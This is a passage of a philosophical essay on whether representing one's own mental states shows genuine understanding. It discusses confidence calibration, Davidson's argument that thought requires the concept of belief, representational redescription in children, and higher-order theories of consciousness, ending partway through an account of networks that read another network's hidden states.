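# Whether Representing One's Own Representations Shows Genuine Understanding

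## Production, understanding and the representation of one's own states

Metarepresentation is the representation of a representation, such as a thought about a thought or a remark about what someone else said. People do it whenever they describe themselves as believing, doubting or misremembering something, and some computer programs now print similar descriptions of their own answers. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how this capacity relates to understanding. Some hold that nothing can have thoughts unless it can think about thoughts, while others hold that self-description develops late, in minds that already understand a lot. Both sides distinguish understanding from mere production, which is giving appropriate output without grasping what it means.

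Suppose someone asks a system, either a person or a program, for the capital of Australia. The system answers, "Canberra is the capital of Australia." When the questioner asks how sure it is, it says 80% and adds, "I believe this, but I may be confusing it with Sydney."

An answer that only names a country's capital shows very little about the system that gives it. A printed almanac contains the same sentence, and a program with a stored list of countries and capitals will produce it every time.

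The figure of 80% looks like an assessment of the answer, and psychologists routinely collect such figures. In a typical experiment, which Koriat (2019) illustrates in *Confidence judgments* with the choice between Sydney and Canberra, the participant picks an answer (the first-order judgment) and then rates how likely it is to be correct (the second-order judgment). A single rating is hard to assess because the answer is simply right or wrong, but over many questions researchers can measure calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely average confidence matches average accuracy. A system that attaches 80% to every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, though its ratings never help anyone find the errors. Resolution, or metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates correct answers from errors. In *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, Koriat (2018) imagines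 a person who has perfect resolution but is wildly overconfident, getting 60% of two-choice questions right while assigning 0.90 to every correct answer and 0.89 to every wrong one.

A confidence figure can therefore help show which answers to trust, if its resolution is good, but it need not come from any insight into the truth. On Koriat's account, people retrieve a small sample of cues, choose the answer that most of the cues support, and feel confident to the extent that the cues agree. When most people share the same misleading cues, their confidence is misleading too. On questions that most people get wrong, people are more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

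The last remark goes further by describing the system's state as a belief that may be false and naming the likely mistake. To mean all this, a speaker needs some evidence about its own state, the concept of belief, and an understanding that beliefs are about things and can be wrong about them. But a programmer could produce the same remark with a simple rule that prints a stock phrase and fills in the runner-up answer whenever confidence falls below 90%. In that program, the remark adds only the name of the runner-up to the confidence figure.

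### Representation, content and aboutness

A representation is anything that stands for something else, such as a map, a sentence or a belief. A first-order state is one that represents something in the world, such as the belief that it is raining. A representation's content is what it represents to be the case, which differs from its reference, the thing it picks out. In an example from Speaks's *Intentionality* (2007), "Dolly" and "the world's most famous sheep" pick out the same animal, but John can believe that the world's most famous sheep is famous without believing that Dolly is.

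Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, which has no special connection with intending to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry treats it as a power of minds. Speaks applies the term more widely, since the needle of a gas gauge is about the fuel in the tank and nobody thinks a gauge has a mind. Philosophers usually reconcile the two views by distinguishing derived from original intentionality. Gauges and maps have derived intentionality, which depends on the people who make and read them. On most accounts, a belief has original intentionality because it is about something without needing an interpreter.

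The almanac's sentence is therefore about Canberra, but only because of its writers and readers. The words "I believe this" can be about a belief in the same way, even if there is no such belief. Speaks observes that the name "Zeus" purports to stand for someone although there is no Zeus. Similarly, a program without beliefs could print "my belief", and the phrase would purport to stand for a belief the program doesn't have.

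Sperber's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on metarepresentation distinguishes mental representations, such as thoughts, from public ones, such as utterances, and points out that each kind can represent either kind. One can think that John believes it will rain, or think that John said so, and one can also say either of these things. The remark about confusing Canberra with Sydney is a public representation of a mental one, which any program that prints English can produce. It is harder to determine whether the system also has a mental representation of its own mental representation, and the wording of the remark cannot show whether it does.

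### Metacognition with and without metarepresentation

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. The standard model, from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), divides cognition into an object level, where learning and remembering take place, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow down from it. A student learning capitals is monitoring when she senses that she hasn't memorized "Canberra", and exercising control when she goes back to that line of the list.

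This definition does not mention beliefs or the concept of belief. The philosopher Proust (2019) accordingly treats metacognition as a set of abilities for controlling and monitoring one's own cognitive activity, and leaves open how a creature does this. A meta-level could track how quickly an answer arrived, or how strongly the cues agreed, without registering that the answer was about Australia. It would then have information about a representation without representing it as a representation.

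Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, complains that researchers use "metacognition" for two different things. His example shows how an animal could use a memory to make a choice without representing that memory. In one kind of experiment, a monkey sees an image and later chooses whether to take a memory test on it or decline. A human participant would explain that she took the test if she could recall the image. Carruthers argues that the strategy itself doesn't require thinking about memory. The participant, human or monkey, can follow the rule "take the test if X was on the screen, otherwise decline", where a memory image supplies the X. If no image comes to mind, the participant declines. The rule refers only to what was on the screen. Carruthers predicts that people who are poor at representing mental states will still decline the right trials, as long as their working memory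 is sound, but that their spoken judgments of their own uncertainty will be less accurate. As far as he knew, nobody had tested this.

Metarepresentation can also occur without self-monitoring. Someone who thinks that John believes it will rain is metarepresenting, but not monitoring any state of their own. Even a thought about one's own state may not involve monitoring that state. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes monitoring based on feelings, such as the feeling of knowing, from monitoring based on beliefs about one's abilities, which may come from teachers or from stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. A speaker who has heard that foreigners often mistake Sydney for the capital could add "I may be confusing it with Sydney" for that reason alone. The remark would be sensible but would reveal nothing about how the speaker arrived at "Canberra".

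Part of the dispute is over what "metacognitive" means. Monists, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls them, count uncertainty as metacognitive only if the subject judges that it is uncertain, a judgment that is itself a metarepresentation. Dualists also count feelings of uncertainty. They cite evidence that 20-month-olds who cannot remember where a toy is will turn to a caregiver for help, well before children talk about their mental states. The dualists' wider usage is more convenient because it leaves open whether a metacognitive ability involves metarepresentation. Self-evaluation that works through signals or feelings, without concepts of mental states, is then called procedural metacognition.

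### Understanding, thought and consciousness

To understand something is, roughly, to grasp it well enough to use it and connect it with other things. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting every question about understanding in the form "Does S understand T?", which specifies both the system and the target. The target makes a great difference in the Canberra case. Understanding the sentence takes little more than knowing what a capital is, which country and city are in question, and that the sentence rules out Sydney. Understanding the subject, Australian government, requires seeing how its parts are connected. Someone who understands it can explain why the founders built a new city when two large ones were competing for the role, and what would change if parliament moved. The paper credits the philosopher James Woodward with the idea that seeing connections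 means being able to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different.

Having a contentful thought about a subject requires less than understanding it. A man who thinks that Australia's capital moves every ten years understands its government badly, but he still has a thought about Australia, since he could not be mistaken about it otherwise.

Performance and understanding also do not always increase together. Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past measurements in a table and gets 83% of the test items right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and gets only 76% right because the formula ignores air friction. A scientist who thinks understanding consists in test performance may credit the table with the deeper understanding. Another,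 who treats performance as indirect evidence of something inside the system, may prefer the formula because it captures how time and distance depend on each other. Only the formula can make a prediction for a time that is missing from the table.

Neither program represents its own states, but it would be easy to add a crude form of self-assessment to the worse candidate. Another column in its table could record how often each entry had proved accurate, and the program could use that record to attach a reasonable confidence figure to each prediction. This would not give the program any knowledge of gravity that it lacked before.

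Whether understanding requires consciousness is a separate question, and philosophers disagree about it. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and is then shown a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. The experience seems to deepen the person's understanding, or perhaps to supply a kind that a being without consciousness could not have. Some conscious states may also lack intentionality. Many philosophers have denied that a throbbing pain is about anything, though Speaks thinks the denial is open to challenge, since people feel pains as located in a part of the body.

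These distinctions block some quick inferences. David Rosenthal's theory, which Sperber cites as a clear case of metarepresentational thinking, holds that a mental state is conscious if a higher-order thought represents it. If the theory is right and a system has such thoughts, some of its states are conscious. This does not settle whether the system understands Australian government, unless one adds a premise linking consciousness to understanding.

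### Three readings of "indicates"

The claim that self-representation indicates understanding can mean that self-representation is required for understanding, guarantees it, or is evidence for it. A single creature that understands something but cannot represent its own states would refute the requirement, and a system that represents its own states but understands nothing of the matter in question would refute the guarantee. Neither case would refute the evidential claim, because evidence can be good without being infallible. Writers who dismiss the whole idea after producing one counterexample have usually overlooked this third reading.

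The strength of a sign of understanding, such as a system's apt remark about its own possible confusion, depends on how often it appears in systems that understand the subject and how often it appears in systems that don't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all systems understand a given subject and that 90% of those show the sign. If 60% of the systems without understanding also show it, then among 200 systems, 90 show it with understanding and 60 without. The probability that a system with the sign understands the subject is then 90/150, or 60%, compared with 50% before the test. If only 10% of the systems without understanding show the sign, the probability is 90/100, or 90%.

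| Systems with understanding that show the sign | Systems without understanding that show it | Probability of understanding if the sign is present | Probability if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 1% | about 91% | about 48% |

The value of the sign therefore depends on how many times more often it occurs with understanding than without it. This ratio is 1.5 in the top row, 9 in the middle and 10 at the bottom. The bottom row describes a sign that most systems with understanding lack. Its presence is still strong evidence of understanding, but its absence is only weak evidence against it, so an animal that cannot describe its thoughts may still understand. The other two readings are the extreme cases. If understanding requires the sign, every system that understands shows it, and a system that lacks it does not understand. If the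 sign guarantees understanding, no system shows it without understanding.

These frequencies need not be the same for people and machines. When a law student does well in the bar exam, examiners infer legal understanding, because people who score highly tend to have relevant knowledge and experience. GPT-4, a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next), reportedly scored in the top 10%, but Chen and colleagues doubt that the same inference applies to it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, discuss a similar problem with tests of whether a system can track other people's beliefs. In one test, a person finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the right answer is that the person expects chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that GPT-3.5 often passed such tests but failed when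 he made a small change, such as making the bag transparent. Later researchers traced many of the errors to a poor grasp of what transparency implies, so the failures do not prove that the model, which is now old, could not represent beliefs. Still, if a test and its answers were in the training text, a pass is weaker evidence than it would be from a child. The training text also contains many examples of people admitting that they may have mixed something up, so a similar admission from a model is weaker evidence than it would be from a person.

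Three positions recur in the literature. The first is that thought or understanding requires self-representation, so a system that cannot conceive of its beliefs as beliefs, and as possibly false, does not really have any. The second, which Proust defended in *Does metacognition necessarily involve metarepresentation?*, is that a system can evaluate its own thinking using signals from the process itself, with no concept of a mind. The third is that self-representation is neither necessary nor sufficient, because content depends on how inner states connect with the world, as in the theories of Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, and understanding depends on what a system can do.

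## The view that thought and understanding require self-representation

A gas gauge represents how much fuel is in a tank but does not represent itself as doing so. In Sperber's summary, Daniel Dennett asks whether richer kinds of representation, perhaps the kinds only humans have, are available only to systems that can also represent their own representations. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of mind and language, believed that all thought requires this ability.

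Others make narrower claims. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that nobody can understand something without understanding that they understand it, but she allows that people can know things without this reflection. The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith and the philosopher Ernest Sosa each describe a higher grade of knowledge that involves reworking or reflecting on what one already knows, and both attribute a lower grade to infants and animals. Proof that a baby has beliefs would therefore refute Davidson's view but not Sosa's.

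### Davidson's argument

Davidson first gave his argument in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and returned to it in "Rational Animals" (*Racionalne životinje* in its Bosnian translation). By "thoughts" he means propositional attitudes, which are beliefs, desires, hopes and other states whose content a sentence can express. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, reduces the argument to three premises:

1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
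2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.

If all three are true, nothing without language can think.

Davidson approaches the first premise through an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat toward an oak tree. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog misses this and stands barking up at the oak. Malcolm says, as most people would, that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks which belief this is if the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. Believing that the cat is in the oldest tree is a different belief, just as in the case of Dolly and the world's most famous sheep, but nothing the dog does seems to show which of the two it has. It might be safer to say only that there is a certain tree and the dog believes the cat is up it. Davidson replies that the dog must still think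 of the tree in some way, and that thinking of it as a tree requires many general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need water and can burn.

People's thoughts depend on a similar network. In *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) argues that someone who wonders whether she is seeing a black snake must already believe that a snake is an animal, has no feet and is smaller than a mountain. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, but without any of this kind, her thought would not be about a snake. Hoping or fearing that a snake is there would depend on the same beliefs, so Davidson treats belief as the central attitude.

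Davidson claimed only that the network suggests there cannot be much thought without language, not that it proves thought needs language. Roskies questions whether all human beliefs have definite content, and points out that even if they do, an inner code could supply it. Jerry Fodor held that thinking takes place in such a code, which a creature could have without being able to speak. In *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, Hans-Johann Glock views the argument from the network more favorably than Roskies does, but finds Davidson's preferred argument, from the concept of belief, unpersuasive.

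That argument supports the second premise, that thought requires self-representation. Davidson defends this premise by considering what it takes to make a mistake. Suppose engineers design a robot with sensors, defenses and the ability to learn, so that it can survive in a hostile place. Some of what it does may count as error to the engineers, who had a purpose in mind, but Davidson sees no reason to credit the robot with any idea of error. Similarly, an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken it for food, but has just reacted to a stimulus. If the worm had the concept of the edible because it eats some things and not others, Davidson points out, then tomato plants would have the concepts of day and night. In his stricter sense, to apply a concept is to judge that something is so, and anyone who judges must have some awareness, however inarticulate, that the judgment may be false.

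A belief can be true or false, and Davidson calls the awareness of this the concept of objective truth. He thinks nobody could have the concept of belief without it. To have any beliefs, in his view, people need the concept of belief and some beliefs about their own beliefs, but they don't need a second belief about each one.

The third premise links the concept of belief to language. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson argues that the concept's role is to help people interpret each other. Suppose a listener can see that the sky is clear, and hears a friend say that it's raining. Either the friend means something unusual by the words, or she has a false belief. The listener needs the idea of belief to allow for the gap between what speakers hold true and what is true. "Rational Animals" adds an analogy with surveying. A person fixed to one spot can tell an object's direction but not its distance,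 while a person who can move can find the distance by taking a second bearing. Davidson suggests that two creatures who respond to the same object, and talk to each other about it, get their idea of an objective world in a similar way. He admits that he does not know how to show that this is the only way.

Roskies finds two gaps here. The surveying analogy doesn't show that speech is necessary, rather than pointing or some other joint activity. And before another creature can give me a second bearing on the world, I must already take that creature to be part of the world and not part of my own experience. These are good objections, but they don't refute the second premise. Even if a creature could acquire the concept of belief without language, it might still need that concept in order to think.

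### What surprise requires

Davidson's main support for the second premise is an example about surprise. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. He is surprised, and he thinks anyone with such beliefs can be surprised in this way. He argues that surprise requires more than first believing the coin was there and then ceasing to believe it. He must also be aware of a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes, and that awareness is a belief about a belief. So a creature that can have ordinary beliefs must also be able to have beliefs about them.

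Surprise probably does not require this much. For the empty pocket to stop a creature short, the creature needs only to expect the coin to be there, perceive the empty pocket, and have a process that compares the expectation with the perception and directs its attention to the pocket if they differ. The expectation and the perception are both about a coin. The comparison responds to a difference between these two representations, but nothing in the creature needs to have the content "my expectation was false".

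The ordinary notion of surprise does not settle whether a surprised person must think about their own expectations. Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel (2012) report in *Surprise* that common sense treats surprise as a brief mental state, with a characteristic feeling, caused by unexpected events such as odd noises or election results. An event is unexpected if it conflicts with an expectation, but this does not by itself imply that the person thinks about the expectation.

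Roskies uses evidence from infants to challenge a different step of the argument. In experiments Karen Wynn published in 1992, five-month-olds watched two toys go behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. If longer looking shows surprise, then surprise doesn't depend on language, and if surprise requires the concept of belief, that concept doesn't depend on language either. Roskies accepts a modest version of this conclusion. She suggests that an infant who trusts her eyes over her mental image of two toys has some grasp of the difference between belief and reality.

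I think this credits the infant with more than the experiment shows. A child who finds one toy where she expected two might think that a toy has gone, or that she was wrong about the number. Only the second thought is about her own belief. Either thought could explain why she looks longer, and so could a mismatch signal that involves no further thought. Behavior that depended on which thought she had would be better evidence. A child who thinks a toy has gone might search for it, while a child who thinks she was mistaken might check other things she had learned in the same way.

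Davidson could therefore deny that the infants are surprised in his sense, but this would damage his own argument. It is plausible that every believer can be surprised if surprise just means being stopped short by something unexpected. If it means realizing that one was wrong, the claim is no longer obvious, and it is close to what the example was supposed to prove. Roskies finds a similar shift in Davidson's use of "concept of belief". The second premise is believable if the concept is a sense that things may not be as they appear, and the third is believable if it is a mature theory of other people's minds, but the argument is invalid if the meaning changes between the premises.

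Davidson also discusses a story by Donald Weiss that shows why Davidson's view of surprise is tempting. Arthur is an intelligent creature from another planet who has no language and has never had company. He finds an unfamiliar metal, heats it and tries to hammer it into shape, but it will not bend. He paces, then sits staring ahead of him for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur was surprised, he must have reflective thoughts. Most readers will feel that Arthur was reconsidering something, but he may have been reconsidering the metal rather than his beliefs. The thought that this kind of metal needs more heat would explain everything he did. If Arthur was reflecting on his beliefs, the story is a bigger problem for Davidson, because Arthur has no language.

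Robert Lurz's dissertation, *Animal Minds* (1998), pursues that second possibility and defends a case in which a creature without language shows beliefs about beliefs. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) makes a broader criticism, arguing that Davidson's defense of both premises is too compressed to convince and that there is reason to doubt the whole strategy of giving the concept of belief such special significance. I think his point about mistakes survives. It takes more to judge that something is food than to eat it, and Davidson is right to ask what more is needed, but the example of the coin in the pocket doesn't show that it is a thought about thoughts.

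### Knowledge in a system and knowledge available to it

Karmiloff-Smith reached a related view by studying children who got worse at a task as they got older. In *If You Want to Get Ahead, Get a Theory* (1974), she and Bärbel Inhelder asked children between about four and nine to balance blocks on a narrow bar. Some blocks were uniform and balanced at the middle, some had a visible weight at one end, and others had a weight hidden inside one end, so they looked uniform but balanced off-center.

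The four- and five-year-olds generally did well. They moved a block back and forth, felt which way it was tipping and corrected it, but they treated each block as a new problem. The six-year-olds did worse. They put every block at its geometric center, and when a weighted block fell, they tried the center again and eventually set the block aside as impossible to balance. By about eight, children could balance all the blocks, taking account of how the weight was distributed.

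Karmiloff-Smith thought the six-year-olds failed because they had learned something. They had a theory, that things balance in the middle, which was false of some blocks but applied to all of them. The younger children had only a procedure. She called the change from one to the other representational redescription: the mind takes information that is buried in a successful procedure and recodes it in a simpler form that other processes can use. The old procedure remains available. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992) she distinguished four levels:

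| Level | What the child has | In the block task |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | A procedure that works but runs only as a whole | Feels the tilt and corrects it |
| Explicit 1 | A simplified representation that other processes can use but the child cannot report | Puts every block at its center |
| Explicit 2 | Conscious access without words | Not separately tested |
| Explicit 3 | Conscious access and verbal report | Explains why a block balances where it does |

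A child can be at different levels in different subjects, so the levels are not stages of the whole mind. According to Karmiloff-Smith, redescription tends to follow success, so she did not see it as a way of repairing failures. She found a similar pattern when she asked children to draw a house or a man that doesn't exist. Children of about four to six mostly changed the size or shape of a part, or left one out. Children of eight to ten also added parts from other things, such as wings on a house. She thought the younger children had a drawing routine that they could run but not easily take apart.

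In *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993), the philosopher Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith contrast knowledge that is in a system with knowledge that is available to it. One example is NETtalk, a neural network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to turn written English into speech sounds. Researchers who analyzed its internal activity found that it grouped vowels apart from consonants. This knowledge was in the network but not available to it, because the network could use the grouping to pronounce words but not for anything else, such as listing the vowels. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith proposed that genuine thinkers can redescribe what they already know and so put it to new uses.

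This is a good account of why flexible knowledge is better than a fixed skill, and flexibility is a large part of what people mean by understanding. But it supports the self-representation view less than it first appears to. The six-year-old's theory is about blocks. It draws on her earlier procedure but doesn't represent that procedure, let alone as something that might be wrong. Similarly, an engineer could attach to NETtalk a second network that read the grouping and printed a list of vowels. The knowledge would then be more widely available, but nothing in the system would represent a representation as such. Only the highest levels, where children can say what they think and why, come close to what Davidson had in mind.

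The well-known block results are also in some doubt. Krist, Horz and Schönfeld studied the task again in *Children's Block Balancing Revisited* (2005) and reported no evidence for representational redescription.

Replacing a theory may require something closer to thoughts about thoughts. Susan Carey and Susan Johnson, in work that Sperber summarizes, argue that metarepresentation helps people notice contradictions and tell appearance from reality, and that they need these abilities to change their basic concepts. Keith Lehrer makes a similar claim about the human mind in general, which he calls a "metamind". He thinks a complex mind resolves the inevitable conflicts among its first-order states by evaluating those states at a higher level. Carey and Johnson's evidence suggests that metarepresentation is not enough. They studied how people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually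 involves intellectual disability, acquire an intuitive theory of biology, and concluded that limited computational capacity is a bottleneck.

### Understanding that one understands

In *Recovering Understanding* (2001), Zagzebski contrasts knowing a proposition with understanding, which she takes to be a grasp of how the parts of something fit together. A person may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia without knowing that she knows it, perhaps because she has forgotten where she learned it and suspects she is guessing. Zagzebski thinks that a person who understands something must be aware that she does, because understanding is by its nature transparent to the person who has it. It would be odd to say that a student has seen how the steps of a proof fit together but has no idea whether she has seen it.

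One worry is that this view leads to a regress. If understanding a proof requires understanding that one understands it, that second understanding seems to require a third, and so on. Zagzebski can avoid the regress because she treats transparency as part of the original state, so the student does not need a second act of understanding directed at the first.

The transparency is harder to reconcile with the idea that understanding has to be accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a debate in which some philosophers hold that the representations that make up a person's understanding must be true, while others point to useful fictions in science, such as frictionless planes. If accuracy is required, people cannot be sure that they understand just by looking inward, because they cannot check the state of the world that way. Zagzebski can avoid the problem because she does not tie understanding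 closely to truth, and allows that competing theories may each give understanding of the same subject. A serious drawback is that a believer in a coherent but wildly false theory would then have as good a claim to understand as anyone else.

Zagzebski says that whoever understands something is aware of understanding it. This is compatible with the fact that people often think they understand things when they do not, but it would be false if someone understood something without realizing it. Imagine an anxious student who insists that she is lost, but who can explain every step of a proof and say what would go wrong if one of its assumptions were dropped. Most teachers would tell her that she understands it better than she thinks. Zagzebski could reply that the student has the abilities without the understanding, but it isn't clear what is missing apart from the student's confidence.

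Sosa avoids this difficulty by recognizing two grades of knowledge. In *Knowledge in Perspective* (1991), he describes animal knowledge as a direct response to the world, through perception or memory, with little or no reflection. Reflective knowledge also involves understanding how one's belief fits into a wider picture, including how one came to hold it. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he puts the distinction in terms of aptness. A belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence, much as an archer's shot may hit the target because of her skill. Animal knowledge is apt belief, and reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

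Sosa gives the example of someone who sees a red surface in normal light and believes that it is red. Unknown to her, a prankster controls both the surface and the lighting, and could just as easily have shown her a white surface under a red light. Sosa says that she has animal knowledge, since good eyesight in good light led her to the truth, but that she lacks reflective knowledge, since she is right only by luck that the conditions are normal. Hilary Kornblith objects that reflection is just another fallible process. Even if Sosa can answer this objection, his distinction does not support Davidson, because the person who lacks reflective knowledge of the red surface still has a belief about it, and an animal may too.

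### Infants and animals

Infants and animals seem to have thoughts long before they have any concept of thought, or without ever acquiring one. Sosa and Karmiloff-Smith can accept this, because their lower grades are meant to describe such creatures. Zagzebski has to be more careful. A two-year-old who takes the lid off a jar before reaching for the biscuit seems to understand something about jars, but she may not understand that she understands it. Zagzebski could say that the child has only a skill, or some scattered knowledge, but this is harder to accept if the child can adapt when someone changes the lid.

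The objection is most serious for Davidson, who says that a week-old baby is no more rational than a snail, although the baby will probably become rational. His first reply is that it can be useful to explain behavior in terms of beliefs even where there are none. An observer who did not know how a heat-seeking missile works might explain its path by saying that it wanted to destroy an aircraft. He would have good reason to say this, but he would be wrong. Davidson concedes that animals behave much more like people than missiles do, and that there is often no better way to explain their behavior. He still thinks that in giving such explanations we assume more structure than the behavior supports.

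This reply shows that the usefulness of attributing beliefs to something doesn't prove that it has them, but it gives no reason to think that beliefs are absent. We have such a reason for the missile, because the wants and beliefs that explain its path belong to the people who built it. That reason doesn't apply to the dog, since nobody built it, so the case against its having beliefs has to come from Davidson's other premises.

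Young children raise a different problem. On the traditional view, children do not pass false-belief tests, such as the one with the mislabelled bag of popcorn, until they are about four. But two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. Roskies argues that Davidson's argument fails whether children acquire the concept of belief late or early. If they lack it until four, the second premise is false. If they have it much earlier, as Onishi and Baillargeon concluded from a 2005 study of 15-month-olds, the third premise is doubtful, since children that young have very little language. Roskies acknowledges that the infant evidence is disputable, and later attempts to replicate such results have had mixed success.

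Davidson would probably not accept passing a false-belief test as the right standard. He requires only an awareness, perhaps quite inarticulate, that what one thinks may be false, and a talkative two-year-old who argues about where the ball is may well have that. He also allows a continuum of cases and sees little point in deciding exactly where thought begins. Roskies considers another reply on Davidson's behalf, that infants' immature capacity for language is enough. This reply does not cover monkeys, which show the same looking behavior but never learn to speak.

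Davidson can also be read more cautiously, as claiming only that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. This reading fits his remarks about the dog and the oak, where the problem is that no evidence would settle what the dog believes. It fits his later work less well, because in the essay on objectivity he says that thought "would not be possible" for a creature with no grasp of objective truth, which is a claim about the creature and not about its observers. The cautious reading is easier to defend, but it allows that the dog may have been thinking about the cat even if nobody could confirm it.

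## Higher-order theories of consciousness and what they say about understanding

Davidson held that a creature cannot think unless it has the concept of a thought. Higher-order theories of consciousness also give self-representation an essential role, but they use it to explain why some mental states are conscious and others are not. Most of their supporters assume that people can think without being aware that they are thinking.

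### Rosenthal's theory

A driver deep in conversation may suddenly realize that he remembers nothing of the last few miles. He must have seen the bends and the other cars, or he would have crashed, yet he does not seem to have seen them consciously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* takes this example from the philosopher David Armstrong. The driver was conscious throughout, in the sense that he was awake and responding to the road, so the puzzle is what his visual states lacked.

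Rosenthal's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2026) starts from the transitivity principle, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of being in it. Rosenthal regards this as common sense and not yet a theory, since nobody would call a desire conscious if the person had no idea they had it. His theory is that this awareness is a thought. A driver who sees a red light sees it consciously if he also has the thought that he is seeing a red light.

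Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, adds that the higher-order thought must be distinct from the state it is about, occur at roughly the same time, and not rest on conscious inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the last condition with someone who concludes from sessions with a psychiatrist that he wants to kill his boss. His thought about his desire is true, but he knows of the desire only by inference, as the psychiatrist does, and it may not feel like a conscious desire.

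The higher-order thought need not be conscious itself. If it had to be, it would need a third thought about it, the third would need a fourth, and so on forever. Rosenthal thinks third-order thoughts do occur, but rarely, which is why people seldom notice their second-order ones. He posits higher-order thoughts because they would explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states, and does not claim to find them by introspection.

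*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) restates a common objection to this way of stopping the regress: if the higher-order thought is unconscious, how can it make anything else conscious? The question is puzzling only if the higher-order thought makes a state conscious by passing on a property of its own. According to the transitivity principle, a state is conscious because its owner is aware of it, and an unconscious state can make someone aware of something. The driver's unconscious seeing, for example, made him aware of the bend, since otherwise he would not have turned the wheel. A critic may still doubt that this sort of awareness, directed inward, is enough to make an experience feel like anything.

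Rosenthal also supports the theory by pointing out that people can report their conscious states. To report a state is to assert that one is in it, and an assertion expresses a thought with the same content. So if a woman says "I believe it's Canberra", without having inferred her belief from her own behavior, she expresses the sort of thought the theory posits. The argument works only if her words are an assertion, and a program's stock phrase may not be one.

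### Inner sense and Lau's reality monitor

Armstrong thought of awareness of one's own mental states as a kind of perception. On his view, which William Lycan also defends, people have an inner sense that scans their perceptions much as their eyes scan a scene. Seeing a red light involves a state with the content *red*, and scanning that state produces another with a content more like *experience of red*. One attraction of this view is that a perception may capture differences that a thought would miss, since people can distinguish far more shades than they have concepts for. Rosenthal replies that thoughts can be very fine-grained, and that inner perception is little more than a metaphor without a dedicated sense modality.

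Other versions change the relation between the two states. Carruthers proposed in 1996 that a state is conscious if the person is merely disposed to have a thought about it. Rosenthal doubts that such a disposition could make anyone aware of the state. Uriah Kriegel proposed that the awareness is part of the conscious state, not a separate one.

The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposes that the inner sense separates signals that reflect the world from signals that the brain has generated itself. His *The Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory of Consciousness* bases this version on neurophysiology and current AI algorithms. As Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, neurons that normally indicate a face may also fire at random, or because someone is remembering or expecting one, so the brain needs a mechanism, which Lau calls the discriminator, to tell these signals apart.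 The discriminator probably combines several cues, such as how far a signal rises above the usual noise, how predictable it is, and whether it changes with the person's intentions.

The discriminator outputs a pointer and a verdict on reliability. In computing, a pointer is a symbol that gives the address of stored information without copying it. If the signal for a red dot is at address 101, the output amounts to "101 reflects the world as it is right now". The belief system then looks up address 101 and acquires a strong disposition to believe that there is a red dot. This disposition persists even if the person knows there is no dot. Michel thinks this explains why nobody can reason a headache away. If the discriminator sends no pointer, the person may still see the dot, but only unconsciously.

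A discriminator can use a pointer without understanding what the pointer refers to, just as a librarian can mark the book at a certain shelf number as reliable without having read it. If the whole system understands anything about red dots, that understanding must come from its perceptions and beliefs, because the discriminator only judges where a signal came from.

Michel follows Lau in imagining a robot with color sensors, a belief system and a discriminator. When noise fools the discriminator, the robot might report an urge to believe that something red is present while knowing that nothing red is there. Michel thinks this robot is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would be like. Lau's theory explains only which states are conscious, so Michel adds a "quality space" theory to explain why experiences feel as they do. On this theory, red looks more like pink than like green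 because the perceiver has more trouble telling red from pink. A robot whose red and blue sensors gave nearly identical signals would find the two colors alike, whatever people told it about them.

### Networks that take another network's states as input

In *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007) built a much simpler system to show how a higher-order mechanism might work. They started from Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's point that the knowledge in a trained network is not available to the network itself, and asked what would happen if a second network received the first one's internal states as input.

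In one simulation, the first network learned to recognize the digits 0 to 9. It had 20 input units for the digit's shape, 10 output units for the possible answers, and five "hidden" units in between, whose activity changed as the network learned. After each digit, the program copied the pattern on the five hidden units to the second network, which had to reproduce the state of all 35 units in the first network from these five numbers. Cleeremans and colleagues trained five pairs of networks for 1,000 rounds, with all ten digits in each round, and then did the same with a smaller second network.

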